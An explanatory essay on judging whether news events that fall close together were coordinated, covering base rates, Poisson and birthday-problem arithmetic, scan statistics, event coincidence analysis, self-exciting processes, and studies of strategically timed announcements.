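# Judging claims of coordination from the timing of news events

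## What a claim of coordination says and what else could explain the timing

People often take the timing of events as a sign that somebody arranged them. For example, observers may infer a plan when several airlines change their baggage fees in one week or a damaging story appears on the morning of a vote. Competition authorities draw this inference about price rises, intelligence analysts about attacks and propaganda, and social media companies about accounts that post the same thing within seconds of each other. The inference is sometimes right, but events also fall close together for many reasons besides coordination.

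Coordination here means two or more parties acting together by agreement, on instruction or after exchanging plans. Observers usually have evidence only of a temporal coincidence, meaning that two or more events fell within a stated span of time.

In an invented case, Alder and Birch sell rival accounting software. At nine o'clock on a Tuesday morning, each announces a new product. By noon, someone has posted the two headlines side by side and commented that the firms obviously planned it.

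For that comment to be true, particular people at Alder and at Birch must have been in touch before Tuesday, directly or through somebody else, and must have agreed on something, such as the date or the price. A claim that omits these details is hard to check. The European Commission had this problem after it accused about forty wood pulp producers of fixing their announced prices together. In the European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the judges asked which producers each of the Commission's telexes implicated, and for what period. The Commission replied that the telexes supported its case against all the producers for the whole period. The judges set the telexes aside because anyone alleging such an offence must establish, among other things, who took part.

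### Six ways to arrive at the same morning

The first possible explanation is chance. Alder picked the Tuesday because its testing finished on Friday, and Birch picked it because its chief executive flies to Tokyo on Wednesday. Neither reason has anything to do with the other firm or with anything the two firms share. Chance leaves no evidence of its own, so an investigator would find only separate records of how each firm chose its date. Over some years of announcements, the investigator would also find that the firms shared a morning about as often as expected if their calendars were unconnected.

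The timing may also have a common cause, such as the opening of the industry's trade fair that day. A common cause is an earlier event or shared schedule that produces several later events without agreement among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* begins with two geysers, a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which suggests a common source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956. Two events are correlated when the probability of both happening is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. A common cause "screens off" the correlation, which means the correlation disappears once the cause is taken into account.

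Suppose Alder and Birch each announce something on half of the year's 10 trade-fair days, but on only one in 50 of the other 240 working days. On average, they will announce on the same morning between two and three times a year. Someone who knew how often each firm makes announcements, but didn't know about the fairs, would expect that to happen about once every two and a half years. Yet the two firms' announcements are independent within the fair days and within the ordinary days.

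If a common cause explains the timing, there should be a date that both firms could have known in advance, and other companies will often have acted at the same time. In early September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released AI models between a Tuesday and a Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that this was partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. That would explain a busy September better than it explains why the releases fell on those three days.

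Not every correlation has a common cause, though. Bread prices in Britain and the water level in Venice have both risen for centuries, and presumably nothing connects them. Similarly, if two firms both release more often as the year goes on, they will share more release dates towards the end.

Imitation means that Birch acted because it saw Alder act. Somebody at Birch has to see the announcement and then have time to respond. If both press releases went out at exactly nine, Birch did not copy Alder's that morning, although it could have copied a leak from the night before. Over a longer record, one would look for a firm that keeps coming second, perhaps with products that seem rushed. In the wood pulp case, the Commission argued against imitation on the grounds that the producer that announced first kept changing from quarter to quarter, so there was no leader for the rest to follow. That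 is a fair argument against a fixed leader. It is weaker against firms that copy whoever moves first, and the court found that news of a price could spread through this market within days, if not hours.

Suppose instead that Birch had its product ready and already planned to announce it on Thursday. Two weeks earlier, Alder had invited reporters to a Tuesday event. Birch heard about it and moved its own launch forward so that Alder wouldn't have the headlines to itself. This is one-sided timing, in which one party chooses its moment in response to another's news without that party's involvement. Birch's files would contain a change of date made after Alder's invitations went out, while Alder's would contain nothing about the change except, probably, complaints.

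The explanation that is hardest to tell apart from an agreement is that each firm foresaw what the other would do. Most customers renew their accounting software in the first week of October, and both firms know it. Alder reckons that Birch will announce on the last Tuesday of September and that it can't afford to be later. Birch reckons the same about Alder. They arrive at the same morning without having exchanged a word. Economists call this conscious parallelism or tacit collusion, as Hay and Murdoch (2021), in *Competing Explanations for Parallel Conduct*, explain. The second name is unlucky for something that involves no agreement. (Parallel conduct on its own is a wider term, for similar actions by several parties at about the same time, whatever the reason.)

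Foresight can explain a choice only if the choice makes sense for each firm alone, given what it expects the other to do. The pulp producers' stable prices meet this condition. A producer that raised its price could expect to lose customers because its rivals would not follow, and one that cut its price could expect rivals with spare capacity to match the cut, so nobody would gain. The files of firms acting on foresight would contain guesses about competitors rather than the knowledge that parties to an agreement would have.

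The remaining explanation is coordination itself. If Alder and Birch planned the morning together, an investigator might find messages, a go-between, the same draft on both firms' computers, or two launch dates that shifted in step. One association of American pulp exporters left clear evidence in its written policy, which provided for members to meet and unanimously fix a recommended price, announce that price to their customers, and warn the group's manager before departing from it. The court annulled the general charge against the pulp producers, but it treated it as self-evident that this group's members had coordinated their announced prices.

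Real cases mix these explanations. In March 2009 the three largest suppliers of laundry detergent in Australia, Unilever, Colgate and Cussons, replaced almost all of their standard powder with a double-strength one. Hay and Murdoch describe a strong common cause. The supermarket chain Woolworths held one major review of its detergent shelves a year, typically set the date six to twelve months ahead, and would probably have made a supplier that missed it wait until the next one. But the suppliers had also discussed a joint changeover at their trade association. Woolworths had told Cussons something about its rivals' plans, and it postponed the review by three weeks, mainly because Unilever could not be ready.

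Colgate and Woolworths settled with the competition regulator and paid penalties of A$18 million and A$9 million. Cussons, which had refused on legal advice to commit itself to a date and a concentration, went to trial, and the judge held that the regulator had not proved any arrangement or understanding against it. Hay was an expert witness for Cussons, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Even so, the outcome is a warning that when firms have contact and their timing matches, as they did here, the evidence still may not prove that a particular firm agreed to anything.

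### "Not chance" is a long way from "agreed"

The comment about Alder and Birch conflates whether the timing was due to chance with whether the firms agreed on it. These are separate questions that require different evidence.

Releases by OpenAI and Anthropic have matched the Alder and Birch story several times. The two companies released leading models within hours of each other in February 2026, and released models on the same day again on 22 September. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕倩, 2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI released an interface that builds charts and forms for the user, while Anthropic released a small, cheap model.

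Judging whether chance could produce such overlaps requires a base rate, which is how often a kind of event occurs in general. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days up to 22 September. Anthropic's base rate was about one flagship release every 33 days.

Testing a claim of coordination also requires a null model, which describes how events would be timed if nobody coordinated them. The simplest version assumes that OpenAI's releases are equally likely to fall on any day of the year. If Anthropic's eight releases fell on eight different days, each OpenAI release had about a 2 percent chance of landing on one of them. Companies rarely launch products on weekends, and counting only weekdays raises the chance to about 3 percent.

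The chance of a coincidence also depends on the window, the span of time within which events count as coinciding. If the window includes a day on either side, the rough estimate of 3 percent rises to 9 percent. An observer who chooses the window after seeing the dates can count almost any pair of announcements as coinciding.

Counting only weekdays, six OpenAI releases would be expected to produce about 0.25 shared release days by chance. The two companies shared at least two. The numbers are small, and people noticed this pair of companies because of the overlaps, but chance alone looks like a poor explanation.

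Rivals who watch each other closely will share dates more often than strangers do, through imitation, one-sided timing or foresight, so shared dates alone don't show that they agreed on them. A commentary on the website of aivancity called the February timing "too perfect to be a coincidence" and went on to describe a race between competitors. These claims are consistent, because competition can produce matching dates without an agreement.

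Hay and Murdoch make the same point with two hypothetical examples. In the first, a university asks for bids on a new building and receives ten that are identical to the dollar. In the second, all the hotels and campsites near a seaside town raise their prices in the week before Christmas. Nobody would put either down to chance. The bids suggest a conspiracy unless the bidders can offer some special explanation, but the price rises don't, because a surge of visitors and a fixed number of beds would raise prices anyway.

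Ruling out chance can raise the probability of an agreement only slightly. Suppose that, of 100 mornings like the one Alder and Birch had, 20 came about by chance, 75 through a common cause, imitation, one-sided timing or foresight, and 5 by agreement. Without the chance cases, the share of agreements rises from 5 in 100 to 5 in 80, a little over 6 percent.

Reichenbach's principle can't establish coordination either. By his definition, a secret meeting and a trade fair are both common causes, because each is an earlier event that makes both announcements more likely. A correlation may therefore be good evidence that the announcements have a common cause without showing whether it was a meeting or a trade fair.

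A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under another. Alder announces on Tuesday, and the evidence is that Birch does too. If the firms had agreed on the date, Birch would keep to it perhaps nine times in ten. Without an agreement, the earlier figures put Birch's chance of announcing on an ordinary day at one in 50, so the ratio is 45 in favour of agreement. On a trade-fair day that chance is one in two, and the ratio falls to 1.8, which is very weak evidence. How far a ratio should change anyone's belief also depends on how likely an agreement was to begin with. Most people who claim coordination from timing compare it with an ordinary day and don't check whether an event such as a trade fair could explain it.

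### What the parties coordinated, and whether they hid it

Some coordination is public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted a joint statement on their websites, in matching words, each with its own name first. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that both companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. The two rivals openly coordinated their publicity, but by their own account each made its discoveries alone. Outsiders can't use dates to check this, because the companies are withholding the exact timelines of discovery.

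News embargoes work in a similar way. A scientific journal sends reporters a paper on condition that they publish nothing before six o'clock on Thursday, and twenty articles appear at that time. The reporters all accepted the same release time but did not agree on what to write, so a reader who took the articles for a campaign would be right only about the coordinated timing.

The reverse also happens. Alder and Birch could agree on a price in March and deliberately announce it three weeks apart. Parties who want to hide an agreement have good reason to avoid a coincidence that would draw attention to it, so different dates are weak evidence of innocence. Anyone who accuses the two firms should state whether they supposedly fixed the hour or the price. An email from a public relations agency that both firms employ might prove that they fixed the hour, but it would not show whether they fixed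 the price.

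## How often unrelated events cluster by chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to test with arithmetic for why the Alder and Birch events fell on the same morning. If we know how often each kind of event occurs, we can calculate how often unrelated events would coincide. That rate is usually higher than people guess.

The standard null model is the Poisson process, which assumes that events occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another, so an event today does not change the chance of another tomorrow. If a window contains m events on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

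Suppose factory fires in a region occur independently, as a Poisson process, with one every ten days on average. The chance that the next fire comes within three days is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, and the chance of waiting more than 20 days is 14 percent. About 63 percent of the gaps are shorter than the average, and the longer ones make up the difference. On a timeline, the fires appear in bunches with quiet spells between them, even though they are unrelated. Many people would expect fires roughly ten days apart, but that would require each fire to make another less likely for a while.

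### Flying bombs on south London

The best-known test of this model uses places instead of times. During the German flying-bomb attacks of the Second World War, people often said that the bombs were landing in clusters. To check this, Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 squares of a quarter of a square kilometre each and counted the bombs in every square. There were 537 bombs, an average of 0.932 per square. The Poisson formula gives each square a probability of e^(−0.932), or 0.394, of having no hits, so about 227 of the 576 squares should have had none.

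| Bombs in the square | Squares expected | Squares counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 226.7 | 229 |
| One | 211.4 | 211 |
| Two | 98.5 | 93 |
| Three | 30.6 | 35 |
| Four | 7.1 | 7 |
| Five or more | 1.6 | 1 |

Clustering would have produced more squares with no bombs and more with several than the formula predicts, and fewer in between. Clarke's counts matched the predictions almost exactly. He measured the fit with a chi-square test, which squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total was 1.17, and random bombing would produce a total at least that large 88 percent of the time. Even so, 43 squares took three or more bombs, and people living in one of them might understandably have thought that someone was aiming at it.

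Clarke suggested that textbook writers might like the example. Feller, whose probability textbook includes it, called the fit "surprisingly good". Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the exercise with bomb positions from the London County Council's damage maps. They didn't know exactly where Clarke had drawn his grid, so they chose a similar rectangle containing 532 bombs. The fit was again very close.

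Clarke deliberately picked an area where the average density of bombs hardly varied. Shaw and Shaw counted the bombs in random circles across the whole of the old County of London, each circle as large as one of Clarke's squares. The average fell to 0.76 per circle because fewer bombs had landed in the north, and the fit was less reliable. The data therefore show no clustering from one neighbourhood to the next within south London, but they don't show that all of London was equally exposed.

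### Shared birthdays and shared dates

The simplest case is the birthday problem, which is to find how many events it takes before two of them probably share a date. If all 365 days are equally likely, the chance that at least two of 23 people share a birthday is 50.7 percent. The second person has a 364/365 chance of not sharing the first person's birthday, the third has a 363/365 chance of not sharing either of theirs, and so on. Multiplying these fractions for all 23 people gives a 49.3 percent chance of no match.

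The number is so low because any two people can match, on any date. As Peterson's *Birthday Surprises* (2005) points out, 23 people form 253 pairs. In general, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/m if there are m possible dates. The chance of no match is about e^(−n(n − 1)/(2m)). This falls to one half when n is about 1.2 times the square root of m, and to 5 percent when n is about 2.5 times the square root of m.

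A year has about 250 working days. An industry that makes 19 announcements a year, fewer than two a month, will more often than not have two on the same day by chance. With 40 announcements, this is nearly certain.

*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989) extends these results, including to near matches. If dates up to k days apart also count, the number needed for an even chance is about 1.2 × √(m/(2k + 1)), because each date now covers 2k + 1 days instead of one. For birthdays on the same day or on consecutive days, that means 14 people instead of 23. *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem* (DasGupta, 2005) gives the exact probabilities as 0.537 for 14 people and 0.888 for 23. Among seven people, the chance that two have birthdays within a week of each other is about 60 percent, according to Peterson. In the working year, 11 announcements give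 roughly even odds that two fall on the same day or on neighbouring days.

Triple matches are much rarer. The chance that three people in a room of 23 share a birthday is only 1.3 percent, and it takes 88 people to pass one half. Diaconis and Mosteller found an approximation for matches of any size, which SAS's *The generalized birthday problem* (2023) sets out as computer code. For N people, c equally likely dates and a match of at least k people, one first calculates

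L = N × e^(−N/(ck)) / (1 − N/(c(k + 1)))^(1/k)

and the probability of a match is then about

1 − e^(−L^k / (c^(k−1) × k!)).

The reasoning is similar to that for pairs. Among N people there are roughly N^k/k! groups of k, and with c possible dates, each group shares a date with probability 1/c^(k−1). Replacing N with the slightly smaller L corrects for overlap between the groups. With 88 people, 365 dates and k = 3, L is 82.9 and the probability that three people share a date is 0.51. With 250 working days, about 69 announcements give an even chance that three fall on the same day.

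Three-way matches are more likely when there are fewer categories. Diaconis and Mosteller considered families in which three people were born on the same day of the month, such as the 16th. If every month had 30 days, a group of 18 people would have an even chance of including three who match. A family that discovers such a match is likely to be amazed, partly because nobody in it had thought about days of the month before.

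### The law of truly large numbers

Diaconis and Mosteller's law of truly large numbers is that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, then in a country of 250 million people it will happen 250 times a day, or close to 100,000 times a year. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay that quotes this passage, applies the law to news. It argues that in a world of eight billion people, the media could fill all their space with accurately reported flukes.

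Pairs of companies can also share announcement dates by chance. Suppose a reporter follows 50 companies, and each makes five announcements a year on working days chosen at random. The chance that two particular companies share two or more dates in a year is about 1 in 320, so the overlap would look impressive if someone had named those two companies before the year began. But 50 companies form 1,225 pairs, so about four pairs will share two or more dates in an average year.

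The law explains a coincidence only when there were enough opportunities for one to occur, though people sometimes apply it to any coincidence. Four pairs are unremarkable among 1,225, but if the same reporter found 40, chance would be a very poor explanation. Anyone who appeals to the law should therefore say roughly how many opportunities there were.

### Five firms in a working year

Suppose that five firms each announce something on one working day in ten, independently. On a given day, the probability that none announces something is 0.9^5, or 0.590. The probability that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 0.328. That leaves a probability of 0.081 for two or more, or about 20 days in a 250-day year. The probability of three or more is 0.0086, or about two days a year.

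Three of the firms, named in advance, would all announce on the same day only about once in four years. But five firms form ten different trios, and an observer who notices three announcements in one day will rarely care which trio made them. The probability of a year with no such day is only about 12 percent.

Adding more firms makes a large difference:

| Firms announcing on the same day | Days a year, with five firms | Days a year, with ten firms |
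|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 20 | 66 |
| Three or more | 2 | 18 |
| Four or more | 0.1 | 3 |

Doubling the number of firms from five to ten makes days when at least three announce something about eight times as common. A longer window also makes clusters more common. Over two working days, each firm has a 19 percent chance of announcing something, and the probability that at least three of the five do so rises from 0.0086 to 0.05. Someone who follows ten firms and looks for three announcements in the same week will find them by chance in most weeks.

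All these figures depend on how often each firm makes announcements. If each firm announced something on one day in 50 instead of one in ten, three of the five would announce on the same day only about once in 50 years, and a morning with three announcements would deserve much more attention.

### The worst week in ten years

In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days, in Ukraine, in Taiwan and on the way to Algeria. In *Another tragic cluster*, published in Significance, the statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated how surprising this was. There had been 91 such crashes in the previous ten years, an average of 0.2 every eight days. The Poisson formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of three or more crashes in one particular eight-day window.

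But nobody had picked out that eight-day window before the crashes. Spiegelhalter argued that we should ask whether such a cluster would be surprising at some point in ten years. Ten years contain 456 separate eight-day windows, and the chance that at least one of them has three or more crashes is 0.41.

Even that is too low, because it cuts the decade into fixed blocks. If a block ends on a Sunday, two crashes that Saturday and a third on the Monday are split between two blocks, so neither contains all three. To avoid this, statisticians slide the window along the timeline and record the largest number of events it contains, which they call the scan statistic. Northern Kentucky University's *Scan test* gives an example with counts of 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 in successive periods. With a window two periods long, the scan statistic is 3, from the second and third periods. Fixed two-period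 blocks starting at the first period would contain at most 2 events each.

Overlapping windows share events, so their results aren't independent and one can't simply multiply the probabilities. In 1982 the statistician Joseph Naus published an approximation that accounts for this. Applied to the plane crashes, it raises the probability from 0.41 to a little over 0.7. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) explains that three is the most likely number of crashes in the worst eight days of such a decade. It also suggests an easier check, in which a computer scatters 91 crashes at random over 3,650 days, counts the crashes in the worst eight-day window, and repeats this 10,000 times. This takes seconds.

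The gap between fixed and sliding windows can be even wider. *Scan statistic approximation for counts in moving window*, which documents a function for the statistical language R, gives an example of events that happen once a week on average. The chance of six or more in one particular week is 0.0006. Over five years of calendar weeks, the chance of at least one such week is about 15 percent. If the seven-day window can start at any moment, the chance is close to 50 percent.

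A calculation like this can also suggest that a cluster was not due to chance. Six cyclists died on London's roads within a fortnight in November 2013. Spiegelhalter and Jody Aberdein, who wrote that "randomness is clumpy", examined how unusual that was. According to road.cc, they concluded that the cluster was a sign of increased danger.

The ordinary scan statistic assumes that the analyst fixed the length of the window in advance. An analyst who tries a day, then three days, then a week has more chances to find a cluster. Naus and Wallenstein's *Multiple window and cluster size scan procedures* gives corrections for searching over a range of window lengths or cluster sizes, but the analyst has to disclose the range searched.

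### Whether one firm's news follows another's

The scan statistic looks for clusters in a single series of events. A claim about Alder and Birch involves two series, and the question is whether Birch's announcements fall near Alder's more often than they would by chance. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for testing this. They developed it for climate research and used it to look for evidence that floods trigger epidemics. It needs only the dates of the events, so it works just as well for press releases.

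The analyst starts with two lists of dates from the same period of length T. List A holds Birch's announcements, which might be responses, and list B holds Alder's, which might have prompted them. The analyst then chooses a window, ΔT, and a lag, τ. An A event counts as a coincidence if a B event occurred at least τ and at most τ + ΔT before it. A lag of zero includes same-day announcements. If the analyst suspects that Birch needs a night to copy Alder, a one-day lag makes sense because it excludes them.

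The result can be expressed as either of two rates. The precursor coincidence rate is the share of A events that had at least one B event in the window before them. The trigger coincidence rate is the share of B events that had at least one A event in the window after them. The two can differ a lot. If Birch made 50 announcements a year (the A events) and Alder made two (the B events), and one Birch announcement fell in the window after each of Alder's, the trigger rate would be 100 percent and the precursor rate 4 percent.

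Suppose that over 250 working days Alder made six announcements, on days 20, 61, 104, 143, 187 and 230. Birch made eight, on days 22, 47, 63, 105, 128, 160, 189 and 215. The analyst had decided beforehand on a window of two days and no lag. Four of Birch's announcements, on days 22, 63, 105 and 189, came one or two days after one of Alder's, so the precursor rate is 4 out of 8, or 50 percent, and the trigger rate is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent.

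If Alder's announcements fall at random, the probability that a particular one lands in the window before a particular Birch announcement is p = ΔT/(T − τ). That formula is for continuous time. For daily data, *CoinCalc* (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016) replaces ΔT with ΔT + 1, because a two-day window with no lag covers three dates: the day of the Birch announcement and the two days before it. So p is 3/250, or 0.012.

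Alder had six chances to land there. The probability that at least one of its N_B announcements did so is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(N_B)

which is 1 − 0.988^6, or 0.070. Each of Birch's eight announcements is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "coincidence" 7 percent of the time. The number of coincidences, K, follows the binomial distribution:

P(K) = [N_A! / (K! (N_A − K)!)] × q^K × (1 − q)^(N_A − K)

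where N_A is the number of Birch's announcements. On average, chance would produce 8 × 0.070, or about 0.56 coincidences. Adding up the probabilities for four, five, six, seven and eight gives 0.0013, so firms with unconnected random dates would match this closely in about one year in 750. Two coincidences would have been much less interesting, since chance produces at least two about 10 percent of the time.

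The window matters as much here as it did for birthdays. With a window of ten days, Birch's record still has four coincidences, but q rises to 0.237 and we would expect nearly two by chance alone. The probability of four or more by chance becomes about 0.10, so the same dates now provide little evidence of coordination.

A small probability can mean that the two series are related or that the formula didn't suit the data. The formula assumes that events in both series fall independently and at constant rates. It also assumes that the gaps between Birch's announcements are much longer than the window. The gaps average 31 days, which is long enough for a two-day window but may not be for a ten-day one. Donges and colleagues expect the formula to be reliable only when both series contain many events, and these contain only six and eight.

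Simulation can relax some of these assumptions. Siegmund and colleagues offer a shuffle test, which keeps the number of events in each series, scatters them at random over the period many times, and counts how often the coincidences match or exceed the real number. This test can handle events that are too frequent for the formula. They also offer a test that builds artificial series by sampling from the observed gaps between events. It suits product launches, since firms seldom launch two major products in the same week, and events that come in bursts. It is still approximate if the length of one gap affects the next.

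Both simulations still assume that no part of the year is busier than another, and this is the assumption that matters most for news. They are as likely to place an announcement in the last week of December as in the middle of September. If Alder and Birch both tend to make announcements at the trade fair, the test will therefore give a small probability even if neither firm pays attention to the other.

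## Why real news clusters without any agreement

Hardly any kind of news is spread evenly over the year, though assuming an even spread makes the arithmetic easy. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008), for example, covers 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements by companies on the US stock market between January 1995 and June 2006. If the five weekdays were equally busy, each would have 20 percent of the announcements, but Monday had 13.8 percent, Friday had 5.7 percent, and the three days in between had the other 80.5 percent. The spread within each quarter was even more uneven. Of the announcements not made on a Friday, 60.6 percent came in the first month of a quarter, 31.1 percent in the second and 8.3 percent in the third.

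The chance that two unrelated announcements fall on the same weekday is the sum of the squares of these weekday shares. Even if Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday were equally busy, that chance would be 0.238, against 0.2 for an even spread. The chance that they fall in the same month of the quarter, calculated the same way, is 0.471 instead of 0.333. If the weekday pattern is much the same all quarter, two unrelated companies will report on the same day about 1.7 times as often as they would with an even spread. For three companies, using cubes instead of squares, the factor is about 3.5.

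Both factors are probably too low, because some weeks within a month are busier than others. They also show that an analyst who ignores the calendar will be most wrong about the larger clusters, which are the ones people notice.

### Calendars that strangers share

Companies report results around the same time mainly because their accounting quarters end together and they all need a few weeks to finish the accounts. Many other kinds of news also follow a timetable. The US Supreme Court opens its term on the first Monday in October and usually issues its last decisions around the end of June, so several of the most disputed rulings of the year may arrive within days of each other. Legislatures rush bills through before a recess. Technology companies save product announcements for conferences, and researchers finish papers in time for conference deadlines.

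Embargoes can make unrelated news appear at the same minute. *Nature* normally lets reporters publish at four o'clock on Wednesday afternoon, London time, and *Science* at two o'clock on Thursday afternoon, Washington time. If two laboratories that have never heard of each other each have a paper in the same weekly journal in the same quarter, the papers have a 1 in 13 chance of becoming public at the same moment. The timing looks far more deliberate than it is to a reader who sees only the time stamps.

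A shared calendar is fairly easy to check for, because the same dates should have been busy in earlier years. News may also slow just before those dates, as people hold it back for the main event.

### One story brings on the next

News organisations also produce clusters by imitating one another, and a calendar of scheduled events would not predict these. They watch each other's coverage, and when one treats a subject as important, the rest find it harder to leave out. In *Two faces of media attention*, Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) studied media storms, which they defined as sudden surges in coverage of an item that keep attention high for a sustained period. They found that storms had a similar structure in US and Belgian news. Coverage during a storm changed less explosively from one moment to the next than ordinary coverage did, but it was more skewed towards a few issues.

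Media storms are hard to predict from the event itself. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the death of George Floyd led Boydstun to ask why some events set off a surge of coverage when very similar ones don't. Her 2026 book with Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith, *Catching Fire in the News*, counts a surge as a storm only if it lasts at least a week.

During a media storm, the agendas of different outlets become more alike. Editors who read each other's front pages can all turn to the same subject without conferring. Outlets can also report events they would otherwise have ignored. After a serious train derailment, for example, reporters may start to cover minor ones, and readers will see a run of derailments even if they are no more frequent than before.

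The usual mathematical description is the self-exciting process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes set out in 1971. In a Hawkes process, unlike a Poisson process, each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of new events at any moment is a background rate plus a contribution from every earlier event, and each contribution fades with time:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the rate at time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by α at first, and β is how quickly that increase fades.

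Suppose a topic produces a fresh story every five days on average, so that μ is 0.2 a day. Each story raises the rate by 0.4 a day at first, and β is 0.5, which halves the extra about every 1.4 days. One story then prompts α/β, or 0.8, further stories on average. Each of those prompts another 0.8, and so on, so a single fresh story leads to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five stories in all, counting itself. The topic averages one story a day. (If α/β reached 1, each story would fully replace itself and the average rate would grow without limit.)

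A Poisson process with the same average of seven stories a week would have weekly counts much closer to seven. Their standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from the average, would be 2.6, compared with about 7.4 in the self-exciting version. In the self-exciting version, weeks with no stories and weeks with 20 would both be ordinary, and four-fifths of the stories would exist only because of earlier ones.

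This formula shows that heavy clustering can arise without any agreement if parties react to each other's news. Fitting it to a list of dates does not prove that anyone copied anyone, however. A busy season also produces bursts, and an analyst who treats μ as constant will wrongly attribute them to imitation. The fit also cannot be used to distinguish copying from a plan in which each party waits for the one before it.

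### Parties that pick their own moment

On 11 September 2001 Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, sent a memo calling it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo is very strong evidence of one-sided timing, because the intention is in writing and the attackers obviously had no part in the government's press releases. Such memos are rare, so researchers mostly look for one-sided timing in long series of dates.

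In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) asked whether Israel timed its attacks on Palestinians to moments when American viewers were busy with other news. They matched daily records of the conflict from 2000 to 2011 with the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC. For each day they measured "news pressure", the time the three leading stories took up, leaving out any about Israel or the Palestinians. Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely when news pressure was high on the following day. The result held after they controlled for the weekday, the month, the year and recent Palestinian attacks.

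*Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) gives a simpler comparison. Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 percent of the days before major political and sports events in the United States, such as elections and presidential inaugurations, and on 38.7 percent of other days. The number of victims per day was also 1.51 times as high before these events.

The details fit deliberate timing better than a hidden calendar effect. Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, followed the pattern, but the targeted killings that the army considered extremely urgent did not. In the earlier paper, the link appeared only after the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, when less intense fighting left more room to choose a day. The timing also matched predictable news. When heavy news followed an Israeli attack, 12 percent of the headlines contained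 words about disasters, compared with 46 percent when it followed a day without an attack. Palestinian attacks did not follow this pattern.

Durante and Zhuravskaya found that reports a day after an attack were much more likely to include footage of funerals and personal stories about civilian victims, which would be a reason to time an attack for the day before other major news. Another possible motive is that American officials are also distracted on the eve of an election. The timing would still be one-sided, but aimed at officials instead of news audiences.

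US presidents seem to do something similar. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, examined the 1,647 executive orders (instructions that need no vote in Congress) that presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. On a typical day, the president had a 10 percent chance of signing at least one. That chance was 2.3 percentage points higher when news pressure on the following day was five minutes higher. This pattern appeared only when the president's opponents controlled Congress and were more likely to object, and it was strongest for orders that were likely to draw criticism. Presidents were more likely to sign orders before scheduled news, such as sport and campaign events. They were no more likely to sign them before earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings, which filled the news just as well, and this makes sense because nobody could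 plan around those events.

These are probably the best studies of one-sided timing, but they provide little evidence about any single event. If strategy explains the whole difference in the Israeli figures, about 27 percent of the attack days on the eve of a major American event (14.5 out of every 53.2) had an attack because of the event, and the rest would have had one anyway. For executive orders, when the next day has five extra minutes of news pressure, the share is about 19 percent, so a commentator who called every such order a deliberate attempt to hide would be wrong about four times out of five.

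Both papers also mention single cases. In 1994, for instance, Silvio Berlusconi's government in Italy issued a decree that freed politicians accused of corruption on the day the national team reached the World Cup final. Durante and Zhuravskaya write that such timing is "hardly a coincidence". They may be right about Berlusconi, but their data are not evidence about his case, and there are enough sporting events in a year that anyone who looks for such examples will find plenty.

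#### Bad news on Fridays

The best-known claim about one-sided timing is that organisations release bad news on Friday afternoons. DellaVigna and Pollet tested whether investors pay less attention on Fridays by comparing how share prices responded to earnings that were better or worse than analysts had forecast. The immediate response was 15 percent smaller on Fridays than on other days and the delayed response was 70 percent larger, as if some investors caught up with the news later. In an earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, they reported that results announced on Fridays were 45 percent more likely to fall short of forecasts. A manager who cared about the short-run share price would have reason to save bad results for a Friday.

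Later work has discredited much of this. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, separated companies that had made at least one Friday announcement from those that never had. The Friday announcers also got a weaker response from Monday to Thursday, and when Fridays were compared with other days among these companies alone, the difference disappeared. Friday had looked special because a different sort of company announced then. In a summary of the work, Vedrashko (2016) likened the original mistake to including women in a study of prostate cancer.

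There is still some support for a narrower version of the idea. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, the same three researchers found that the worst earnings news came out on Friday evenings, the only slot in which they saw opportunism, and that insiders then traded in the direction of the news. In *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) applied the correction again and found that the weaker US response on Fridays disappeared for every kind of announcement except earnings. They found no Friday effect in Australia, where companies must disclose important news continuously. The question isn't entirely settled for earnings, but a Friday release on its own is poor evidence that a company had something to hide.

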